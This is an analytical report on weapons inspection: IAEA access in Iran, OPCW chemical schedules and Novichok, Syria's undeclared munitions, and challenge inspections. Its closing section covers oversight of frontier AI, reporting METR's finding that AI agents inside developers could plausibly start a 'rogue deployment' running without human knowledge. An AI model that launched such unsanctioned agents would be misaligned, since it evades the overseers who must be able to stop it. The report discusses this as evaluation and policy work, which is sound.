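The agency knows even less about the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex. If Iran had not stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, the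 agency would have received information about the plant when Iran decided to build it.

Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' lack of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", and President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Damaged sites are dangerous, and a government under attack has reason to fear that information about its uranium will help its enemies choose targets.

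This defence does not cover everything that Iran has withheld. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities unaffected. In February 2026 the agency also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed tunnel. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman went further and said the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, because the board adopted it the day before the first attack and based it on events going back to 2019.

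The board waited 15 months to report that finding to the Security Council, and did so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The four governments that proposed the resolution said the delay had given Iran time to change course. The Arms Control Association doubts the Council will act, because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any measure.

### Skill, access and tips

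Inspectors' skills improved a great deal after 1991. They could date plutonium in North Korea, identify uranium in the remains of Syria's reactor, and use particles from renovated rooms to disprove Iran's account. But in each country, they eventually needed more access to learn more. They had the legal right to conduct a special inspection in North Korea and to inspect declared facilities in Iran, but could not make either government comply. In South Africa and in Syria after Assad, where governments cooperated, they resolved most of their questions with much the same tools.

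Inspectors' remaining weakness in skill is finding secret sites. The early leads to the Syrian reactor, Natanz and Iran's later undeclared sites came largely from foreign intelligence or opponents of the government. Better image analysis and trade data may help, but the example of the 5,000 buildings suggests that an agency searching whole countries will usually need someone else to narrow the search.

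These cases are weaker evidence about the Additional Protocol than they seem, because Syria did not have one in force when it built its reactor and Iran was not applying it when it built Natanz. Nobody can count the secret plants that governments decided against because inspectors might find them. The protocol may therefore have prevented more cheating than the known cases show, while remaining weakest in the few states that refuse it.

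## Can chemical inspectors recognise weapons their lists did not foresee?

Nuclear inspectors know which materials to look for, because a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Chemical inspectors have a harder task, because chemists can keep inventing new poisons. One family of nerve agents existed for decades before any treaty list included it.

### A broad ban and three lists

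The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, so a new poison is illegal from the day a government makes it as a weapon. But inspectors cannot observe purpose, and many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Armies have used chlorine as a weapon, but it also purifies drinking water. The negotiators therefore based routine inspections on the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called Schedules.

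Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 contains weapon ingredients and some toxic chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains weapon ingredients and toxic chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, a gas used as a weapon in the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Declaration and inspection rules are strictest for Schedule 1.

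Suppose a government invents a nerve agent that is on none of the Convention's lists and makes four tonnes of it, about as much as all the VX that Iraq admitted to making. This violates the Convention, and the government is obliged to declare the agent, but a cheating government won't. No list would lead inspectors to the plant. They may visit a plant that makes only unlisted chemicals if it produces more than 200 tonnes of them a year, but this one produces four. The government might instead hide the work inside a big commercial plant that inspectors do visit. Even there, the Convention tells them to check in particular for Schedule 1 chemicals, and the new agent is not in Schedule 1.

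Negotiators needed lists because companies have to know which chemicals to report, and inspectors cannot investigate every toxic substance. But the negotiators drew up the Schedules mainly from weapons that armies already had, so routine inspection is better at stopping a government from repeating an old programme than at finding a new kind of weapon.

### The Novichok agents

In the 1970s Soviet chemists began a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to develop a new family of nerve agents. Outsiders came to call them Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". In September 1992 two chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fyodorov, revealed the work in a Moscow newspaper. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) reports that negotiators in Geneva adopted the text of the Convention in the same month.

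Mirzayanov had worked at the institute that developed the agents, making sure that no traces outside its buildings would alert foreign intelligence. The Russian authorities arrested him that October for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. They would have had little reason to charge him if there had been no secret to reveal. At least two other scientists from the programme talked to the press in the early 1990s.

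Western governments said almost nothing in public about Novichok agents, although some knew a good deal. German newspapers reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and told its allies what it learned. After Mirzayanov published a memoir in 2008, the United States instructed its diplomats, in a cable that later leaked, not to discuss the book with other governments. In their report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichok agents existed.

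There was a respectable reason for this silence. Adding an agent to a Schedule publishes its chemical identity, which could help other governments or terrorists make it. But secrecy meant the OPCW's inspectors had nothing to compare a suspicious sample with.

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes that had been the largest in the world. Inspectors had watched the destruction for years and had good reason to trust the figure. But Russia had not declared any Novichok agent, and inspecting the declared weapons could not show whether Russia had any.

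On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Eight days later the British government announced that the poison was a Novichok agent. An OPCW team then took its own samples, and in April the laboratories it had chosen confirmed the identification. That summer a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent poisoned two more people nearby, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

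Russia denied any part in the attack. It also said that neither it nor the Soviet Union had ever had a programme called Novichok, and suggested that Britain or another Western country had made the poison. That denial of a programme conflicts with what several of its own scientists had said, though it could be literally true if the programme was called Foliant.

Russia had a stronger argument about the poison's origin. Details of the agents had been public for a decade, so identifying the poison could not show who had made it. The head of Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, said his staff had not established where it came from. Chemists can sometimes trace a sample through its impurities, but the OPCW reported that this one had almost none. Britain's case against Russia relied on other evidence, such as the movements of two men the government identified as Russian military intelligence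 officers travelling under false names. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

On 27 November 2019 the OPCW's members added four entries to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect. They acted on one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The new entries came into force on 7 June 2020, more than 27 years after Mirzayanov's article and 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

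The list was soon out of date again. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found that the poison resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list.

Experts can therefore recognise an unlisted weapon, as they did in the Skripal and Navalny cases. But in both cases they could take samples from a victim and test them for any poison. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* explains that analysts investigating an alleged attack may search for chemicals that are on no Schedule, whereas on a routine factory visit they test only for scheduled ones.

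### What the reference library leaves out

Inspectors mostly analyse samples with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. It separates a mixture into its components, breaks each one into charged fragments and measures their masses. To identify each component, software compares its pattern of masses with those in a reference library. The OPCW's central library covers about 5,000 chemicals. The organisation's own laboratory and a network of designated national laboratories supply the data, outside experts check them, and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, approves each addition. Inspectors in the field carry a smaller library drawn from the central one, according to the OPCW (2026).

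A company can insist that inspectors run the instrument in a restricted mode, which compares the sample only with the OPCW's library and not with the large commercial libraries chemists normally use. Governments wanted this limit because an unrestricted analysis could reveal nearly everything in a reactor, including the ingredients of an unpatented drug or pesticide. Inspectors come from many countries and all eventually leave the OPCW, and some might then work for a competitor.

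The restriction also hides weapons that are missing from the library. If a sample contains a commercial pesticide, a harmless by-product and a new nerve agent, the software finds no match for any of them. The inspectors then correctly report that they detected no scheduled chemical, as they would if the nerve agent were absent.

Some scheduled chemicals are missing too. Several entries in Schedule 1 cover whole families, in which parts of the molecule can vary. If an entry allowed 20 alternatives at each of three positions, it would cover 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 chemicals, more than the entire central library. (The numbers are invented, but the OPCW acknowledges that its library may lack the very scheduled chemical that a plant is making.)

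Besides protecting trade secrets, a narrow library produces fewer false alarms. Many pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so a search for anything suspicious would often turn up something innocent. The OPCW regards false positives as the biggest problem in its sampling, because wrongly accusing a government would do great political damage and make the OPCW's other results less credible.

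Inspectors can send samples out for fuller analysis. They divide each sample into eight portions, use two on the spot, give one to the host government and keep five in reserve. If the Director-General agrees, at least two independent laboratories test the reserve. But inspectors seldom take samples on routine visits. When the OPCW described the procedure in about 2014, it carried out eight to ten missions with sampling a year.

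The library has improved since Salisbury. The OPCW's January update (2025) included data on the agents listed in 2019 and on some unscheduled chemicals that the Executive Council had approved three months earlier. Listing an agent does not by itself give laboratories this information. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), the advisers complained of significant gaps in their knowledge of the new Schedule 1 agents, more than three years after members had voted to list them. They asked governments for analytical data, details of how the agents break down and what traces they leave in the body, and evidence on whether inspectors' protective equipment would work. Some governments probably had much of this information, since defence laboratories study such agents to protect soldiers, but they also had reasons to keep it secret.

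### Choosing which factories to visit

Chemical inspectors also have to decide where to take their instruments. Member states have declared roughly 4,000 plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals and are large enough to inspect. The Convention requires the OPCW to choose among them by a weighted random draw, for example by computer. The weights reflect what the OPCW knows about each plant and its activities, along with a fair geographical spread. Inspectors are therefore more likely to visit a plant whose owner could easily convert its equipment to weapons work than one that makes a single bulk product.

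The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2024. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2024) reports that inspectors completed 82 between March and July, 52 of them at plants of this kind. If that share held all year, inspectors would have visited about 127 of the 4,000 plants. If plants were chosen purely at random, each would have about a 3 percent chance of being inspected in any one year and a 28 percent chance over ten years.

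The Convention also limits how many inspections each country can receive per year at these plants and those that make Schedule 3 chemicals. The maximum is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections, or 8 percent of its sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive up to 20, or 2 percent. The cap spares large industries much disruption, but it means inspectors can visit the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most places to hide a small weapons project.

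Officials and plant staff have time to prepare for a routine visit. In India, escort officers from NACWC, the authority that carries out the treaty there, arrive before the inspectors to get the plant ready. A member of the plant's staff then briefs the inspectors on its layout, its activities and any scheduled chemicals. The briefing, including a tour of the site, takes no more than three hours. This is a sensible way to check an honest company's declaration. A short-notice inspection of an undeclared site would require a member state to demand a challenge inspection, and none ever has.

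### New ways of making chemicals

The Convention's inspection rules assume that making chemical weapons requires recognisable equipment, ingredients and experts. New technology is making all three assumptions somewhat less reliable. The OPCW's advisers noted in 2023 that 3D printers could already produce chemical reactors and work with chemically resistant plastics. A government that prints its equipment has less need to import it, so it leaves fewer of the trade records that helped UNSCOM uncover Iraq's biological weapons.

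The latest advice, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes from 15 experts who spent 2025 studying how AI affects the Convention. It describes software that works backwards from the molecule a chemist wants to simpler ingredients and a possible sequence of reactions. Making a nerve agent used to take years of practical experience, and the experts think such software reduces the expertise and time needed to plan the work. The report also describes "cloud laboratories", where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identified 15 organisations that offer this service.

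In principle, someone could combine the two and have a complex molecule designed and made without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. The group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give "only a partial picture". The most useful signs of a weapons project might be unusual requests to a design program or attempts to use it anonymously. Companies hold the records of such use, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI. The group therefore recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell such tools, especially those that do not check who their customers are, and try to persuade them to take precautions.

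AI has so far made it easier to design a toxic chemical than to produce one. The group cites an experiment in which researchers adapted a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules, including relatives of known agents. The model predicted that these molecules would be highly toxic, but the experiment did not produce working weapons. The OPCW's Director-General reported that AI experts who met at the organisation in April 2024 agreed that AI could already generate formulas for dangerous new chemicals but that producing them remained very difficult. The 2026 report is somewhat less reassuring, because robots are beginning to do the practical work too, although automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research.

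AI could also help inspectors recognise weapons that are not on their lists. The group says that thousands of possible relatives of known agents fall outside the current controls and may be just as lethal. It recommends using AI to map these chemicals and to find ways of making known agents without the scheduled ingredients. It also recommends using AI to predict the signal an unfamiliar agent would produce in an instrument, so that a laboratory might recognise the agent without having had a sample of it.

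This would have been valuable before Salisbury, but it would help less with factory inspections. Inspectors can't use a predicted fingerprint in restricted mode unless the Executive Council lets them add it to their library. Any map of unlisted weapons would also be dangerous if it leaked, so governments would again have to choose between informing inspectors and keeping the information from would-be attackers.

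The group also wants software to read and compare members' declarations, with people checking the results. In 2022, importing and exporting countries gave conflicting figures for 618 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, involving 94 member states. The OPCW found these discrepancies with its existing methods, but governments reported resolving only a few of them. Software would find mismatches sooner, but it could not make governments explain them.

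### Inspectors who have to leave

When an instrument finds no match, inspectors have to rely on their own judgement. An experienced chemist may notice, for example, that a plant has far more ventilation than its product requires. But experienced inspectors have to leave, because the OPCW normally limits staff to a total of seven years. Member states did not want a career organisation, and the usual argument for the limit is that rotation brings in people with recent technical experience and shares the posts among more countries.

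The drawback is that nobody builds up the long experience that made UNSCOM's returning inspectors so useful. If inspectors joined at a steady rate and all stayed for seven years, they would average three and a half years' experience.

The pandemic made the loss worse. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), a decision by its member states, noted that there had been few inspections from 2020 to 2022, so new inspectors had not gained enough experience for promotion. Someone who joined at the start of 2020 would have spent three of their seven years with few inspections to work on. The decision also warned that 21 team leaders would reach the end of their terms in 2023, leaving a shortage of experienced inspectors.

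Thirty-five inspectors reached the end of their terms in 2023, including the 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). That July, the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. New inspectors would no longer gain experience of real munitions and agents by routinely watching them being destroyed, as their predecessors had.

Both decisions let the Director-General rehire former inspectors when no other qualified candidate is available. Former inspectors must first have had a break from the organisation, and can return once, for up to three years. The 2022 decision limited rehired inspectors to 20 percent of the inspectors employed. The 2024 decision changed this to 20 percent of authorised posts, which allows more rehires when posts are vacant. If the OPCW had filled 80 of 100 authorised posts, for instance, the limit would rise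 from 16 to 20.

Member states describe rehiring as an exceptional and interim measure, but they first allowed it in 2014 and have renewed it four times. They evidently need the experience they lose by limiting how long inspectors can serve. The rehired inspectors are supposed to train their successors, which may preserve some of that experience, but a three-year return only postpones the loss. A longer limit for a few specialists would be simpler, and most staff could still rotate.

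The OPCW now has trouble paying its current staff. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. She told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A long pause would delay inspections and deprive newer inspectors of practice that their predecessors also missed during the pandemic.

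## Why did Syria's hidden chemical weapons escape inspectors until 2026?

In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets in Syria that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared. The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration for twelve years, and from 2017 it had strong evidence that Syria still had nerve agents. Its inspectors found the weapons only after a new government took over and helped them look.

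### The declaration of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped negotiate an alternative in which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal under supervision. Syria joined that September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. By June 2014, ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction. The OPCW later confirmed that all of the declared chemicals and all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

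Inspectors could do this well because Syria had told them where to look. To check whether Syria had left anything out of its declaration, the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014, which questioned officials, visited sites and took samples. The team kept finding gaps. Syria had declared, for example, that it never used one of its production plants, but in 2020 the team concluded that Syria had made nerve agents there or filled weapons with them. The next year Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, and its talks with the team stalled.

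The OPCW had raised 26 such issues and resolved seven by May 2026, according to its 152nd monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify. As in earlier reports, the OPCW judged that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

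That wording does not quite accuse Syria. UNSCOM could have written the same about Iraq in 1998, when Iraq had no stockpile despite the gaps in its records, but in Syria the attacks continued.

### Sarin after disarmament

From 2014, helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on rebel-held areas. These attacks violated the Convention but revealed little about hidden stocks, because chlorine is easy to buy for water treatment. Sarin has no civilian use, and Syria claimed to have given up everything needed to make it. In April 2020, OPCW investigators blamed Assad's government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must either have kept some sarin or started making it again.

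Another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW compared the sarin with an ingredient from Syria's declared stock and found the same chemical markers in both. Laboratories could study the ingredient because Syria had surrendered it for destruction.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the Convention. They could do little more, since Russia was protecting Assad and in 2017 had vetoed UN sanctions over chemical attacks. The OPCW's investigators have still not finished investigating the attacks of those years. Their fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns one at Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

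### The finds of May 2026

Two months after Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, went to Damascus and spoke of a reset after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. By late May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. The teams found two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels.

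The team that made the main discovery set out at the beginning of May for several undeclared sites that the OPCW considered a high priority. The sites lay roughly between Hama, Homs and Latakia, according to UN (2026). The OPCW's report of 24 May lists dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Reuters that the finds included more than 70 rockets and bombs, raw ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and the stabiliser hexamine, as quoted in al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026).

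On 4 June, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta in 2013, and that the bombs were of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The May report does not compare the weapons with those from earlier attacks. The American delegate later named the weapons as Volcano rockets and M4000 bombs, according to an automatic transcript (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). A Volcano is a short-range rocket with an oversized warhead. UN inspectors who measured the remains of such rockets at Ghouta estimated that each warhead held about 56 litres of liquid.

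The matching design makes it harder to believe Assad's claim that his opponents carried out the Ghouta attack. It does not show that these rockets came from the batch fired there, because "the same type" means only the same design.

Syria's new government amended the country's declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage sites for the finds, and the munitions, which were empty. The UK government's *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in our commitment to the complete elimination* calls the discovery unequivocal proof that Assad lied when he said he had no active programme after 2014. But the empty munitions could be left over from before 2014, so on their own they prove only that the declaration was incomplete. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence of an active programme.

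In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, writes that the OPCW confirmed a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's report mentions undeclared weapons but does not discuss intent. Abdulghany is probably right that the deception was deliberate, though, since a government is unlikely to overlook dozens of weapons of the types it has been using.

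Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and was assigning blame before anyone had properly examined the finds. By September Russia was praising Syria's cooperation, though it still accused the OPCW of dragging out the Syrian case for political reasons. The finds count against that accusation, because the OPCW had kept the case open over this kind of omission.

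### Who led inspectors to the weapons?

The OPCW credits the Syrian authorities with supporting and coordinating the May mission. According to a UN summary of the June meeting, Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, claimed that Syrian experts had played a leading role. Reuters reported that Syrian teams had located the weapons after working with inspectors for months. The OPCW and the Syrian government both have an interest in taking credit, and none of these accounts identifies the informant or document that led to a particular site.

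The OPCW had much more inside information than before. By June, Syria had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits. It had also arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme.

### The position in November

In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. If Katoub's count was right, about 30 of the munitions found in May remained.

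On 24 November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a team had identified more suspicious equipment early that month. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, a report for the Syrian state news agency. They need to, because inspectors visited about 20 places in the first 14 months, and at that pace another 80 would take more than four and a half years. The OPCW's budget crisis may not slow the work much, because a separate trust fund pays for the Syrian missions and, according to the American delegate, covers their expected costs for 2026 and 2027.

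Although Syria's government was cooperating with inspectors, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors visited it in January 2026. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* warn that other weapons may still be buried or vulnerable to theft.

Katoub does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Katoub partly blames Israeli air strikes for complicating the search. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed what it called his residual chemical weapons to keep extremists from seizing them. The strikes may have destroyed real weapons, but they probably also destroyed evidence, and inspectors may never learn how much was there.

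### Knowing that weapons exist and knowing where they are

After 2017 the OPCW had good reason to believe that Syria was hiding something. The sarin at Ltamenah must have had a source, but inspectors could not use its chemistry to find a particular shed near Homs. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty with the reactor that Assad's government built in the desert, and foreign intelligence found it first.

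Suppose a country has 100 suspicious sites, four of which hold weapons. If inspectors visit ten at random, they have about a 35 percent chance of reaching at least one of the four. Now suppose a former officer helps them rule out 80 sites, leaving 20 that include all four. Ten random visits then give them about a 96 percent chance. These numbers are invented and assume that nobody moves the weapons, but the example suggests that a good informant can help more than many extra visits.

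Better instruments would have made little difference. Laboratories had already matched the sarin from Khan Shaykhun to Syria's own stock, so a more sensitive test would only have confirmed what the OPCW believed. Portable detectors could have helped inspectors once they were in the right place, but it is easier to recognise an empty rocket in storage by its shape than by chemical testing.

Freer access would have helped more, although the OPCW already had nearly unlimited access on paper. In September 2013 the Security Council ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. The OPCW's Executive Council also said inspectors should visit any site a member state identified as suspicious, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. In practice inspectors depended on Assad's officials for visas, escorts and safe passage through a civil war. In May 2014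 attackers used a bomb and gunfire against an OPCW convoy that was on its way to investigate chlorine attacks.

Insiders and documents would probably have helped most, because inspectors could have learned from them which sites to demand access to. Iraq's officials handed over crates of papers when they feared what Hussein Kamel would reveal, but nobody with similar knowledge forced Assad to do the same. A Syrian officer who talked to inspectors under Assad would have risked his life, and his information would have helped only if inspectors could reach the site before the government cleared it.

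The timing of the 2026 discovery supports the view that lack of information hindered inspectors more than lack of access. Inspectors had a cooperative host from March 2025 but made the main find only 14 months later, after interviewing weapons experts and receiving boxes of documents. The timing isn't conclusive, because inspectors also lost time when they had to leave Syria during the war with Iran in March 2026, and access, witnesses and documents all became available after the same change of government. Still, if access alone had been enough, inspectors would probably have found the weapons sooner.

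### How a challenge inspection works

Under the Convention, any member that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand an inspection of any place in that state's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The member sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, naming the site and the concern.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters vote |
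| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The Director-General gives the accused state the request |
| Within 36 hours of the team's arrival | The host takes the team to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours of the team's arrival | The host lets the team inside |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless both sides agree to extend |

The voting rule makes the inspection hard to block. At least 31 of the Council's 41 members have to vote to stop it, so a few allies of the accused state cannot do so alone.

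The host can still protect its secrets through what the Convention calls managed access. For example, the host may cover equipment, lock away unrelated papers, or restrict sampling to a test for scheduled chemicals. If it does not give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

The weak point is the delay before inspectors get in. With the shortest notice and the longest permitted delays, a host has 48 hours before inspectors reach the edge of the site and five days before it must let them in. For part of that time inspectors can monitor the exits and check lorries, but they have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. Five days is too short to dismantle a large chemical plant, but a government could load 70 rockets and bombs onto lorries in a night, before any inspector reached the gate.

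### Why nobody has demanded one

No state has demanded a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, even though the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of violating the Convention.

An inspection that finds nothing could harm the state that requested it. The accused government would announce that the OPCW had cleared it, and might demand an inspection in return. The requesting state may also have to reveal what its spies know, since if it names a building, the other side learns that somebody has been watching it. If the Council finds that the requesting state abused the procedure, it can consider making that state pay the costs.

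Suppose that a government gains G by exposing a cheat and loses L if inspectors find nothing. It benefits on average from demanding an inspection only if the chance of success is higher than:

L / (L + G)

If a failed inspection would hurt a government three times as much as a successful one would help it, the government needs more than a 75 percent chance of success to justify requesting one. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that a rival has hidden weapons. If the rival does, the government estimates a 60 percent chance that it has identified the right building, and a 70 percent chance that the weapons will still be there when inspectors get in. The chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40 percent. A government can therefore be almost certain that a rival is cheating and still have good reason not to request an inspection.

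Syria also shows that the state with the best information may not be able to demand an inspection. Israel bombed sites where it believed some of Assad's remaining weapons were. But it has signed the Convention without ratifying it, so it could not demand an inspection itself and would have had to persuade a member state to act on its intelligence.

### What governments and the OPCW do instead

Governments usually begin by asking questions. Under the Convention, a member can ask another to explain a doubtful matter, and the other has ten days to answer. In October 2021, 45 states put questions to Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, and the exchange did not resolve the matter.

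A member can also ask the OPCW for technical help, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning and Ukraine has done during its war with Russia. This is much less confrontational, because the state inviting the inspectors says it is the victim. But the inspectors then go to the site of the attack, whereas a challenge inspection could take them to where the poison was made. The OPCW's team in Salisbury could identify the nerve agent but had no right to enter a Russian laboratory.

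The OPCW created special teams to examine Syria's declaration, establish whether chemical attacks had taken place and identify who was responsible. They gathered much of the evidence against Assad's government but still needed its consent to work inside the country. In 2020 the Executive Council also ordered inspections of particular Syrian sites, but in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for conditions safe enough to begin them.

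### A dead right or a deterrent?

Some critics think the right to demand a challenge inspection no longer has any force. Nobody demanded one in Syria after sarin attacks that the OPCW blamed on the government, so other governments have little reason to fear one. Disuse also makes the right politically harder to use, because the first request in nearly 30 years would be a diplomatic crisis, while frequent requests might become routine. Governments have also weakened the right in other ways. For example, a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the Convention allows no such refusal.

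Defenders of challenge inspections answer that they can deter cheating even if no one requests them. A government planning a secret weapons plant has to consider that a defector or satellite could lead inspectors there within days, and it may decide against building one. On this view, states are right to save such a serious accusation for cases with very good evidence. Syria is also a weaker example of disuse than it seems, because a 2013 decision gave members a simpler way to name suspicious sites there. A challenge inspection would have depended on the same Syrian officials for visas and escorts.

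As with the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the record cannot show how much cheating the threat of inspection has prevented. The time limits suggest that the threat may well discourage a government from hiding a large plant that it could not clear in five days, but can do little about small stores like those in Syria.

Governments could make challenge inspections more credible by using them first for minor questions between friendly states, where finding nothing would embarrass nobody. This would also give the OPCW practice. It rehearses these inspections in mock exercises, but it limits how long staff may serve, so generations of inspectors have left without ever carrying out a real one.

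## How far do AI inspectors trail frontier systems?

No treaty gives governments the right to demand an inspection of an AI company, although several proposals would create that right. Today's inspectors of frontier models mostly rely on access that developers grant voluntarily, so developers largely decide what they see. Their tests are also becoming less useful, because models keep improving while inspectors build new ones.

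### Who inspects, and on what terms

METR, an American non-profit organisation, measures what AI models can do and reviews developers' claims about risk. It works by agreement with the companies and has no power to enter them. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation in the British government's science department, also tests models that companies hand over, sometimes before release. In November 2026 it had four days to test an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. This let the institute measure abilities that the public version is supposed to withhold.

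A third group of inspectors does not exist yet. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promise follows from an accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

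The deadlines also come in an awkward order. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, a month after the auditors are due to start. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but has no agreed minimum to compare those rules with.

METR's access to AI companies is less secure than even the limited access nuclear inspectors had at Tuwaitha in the 1980s. A company can stop inviting METR, whereas a binding agreement entitled the inspectors to enter their four locations, and Iraq could not have withdrawn from it quietly.

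### What four companies let METR test

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an inspection of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

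METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

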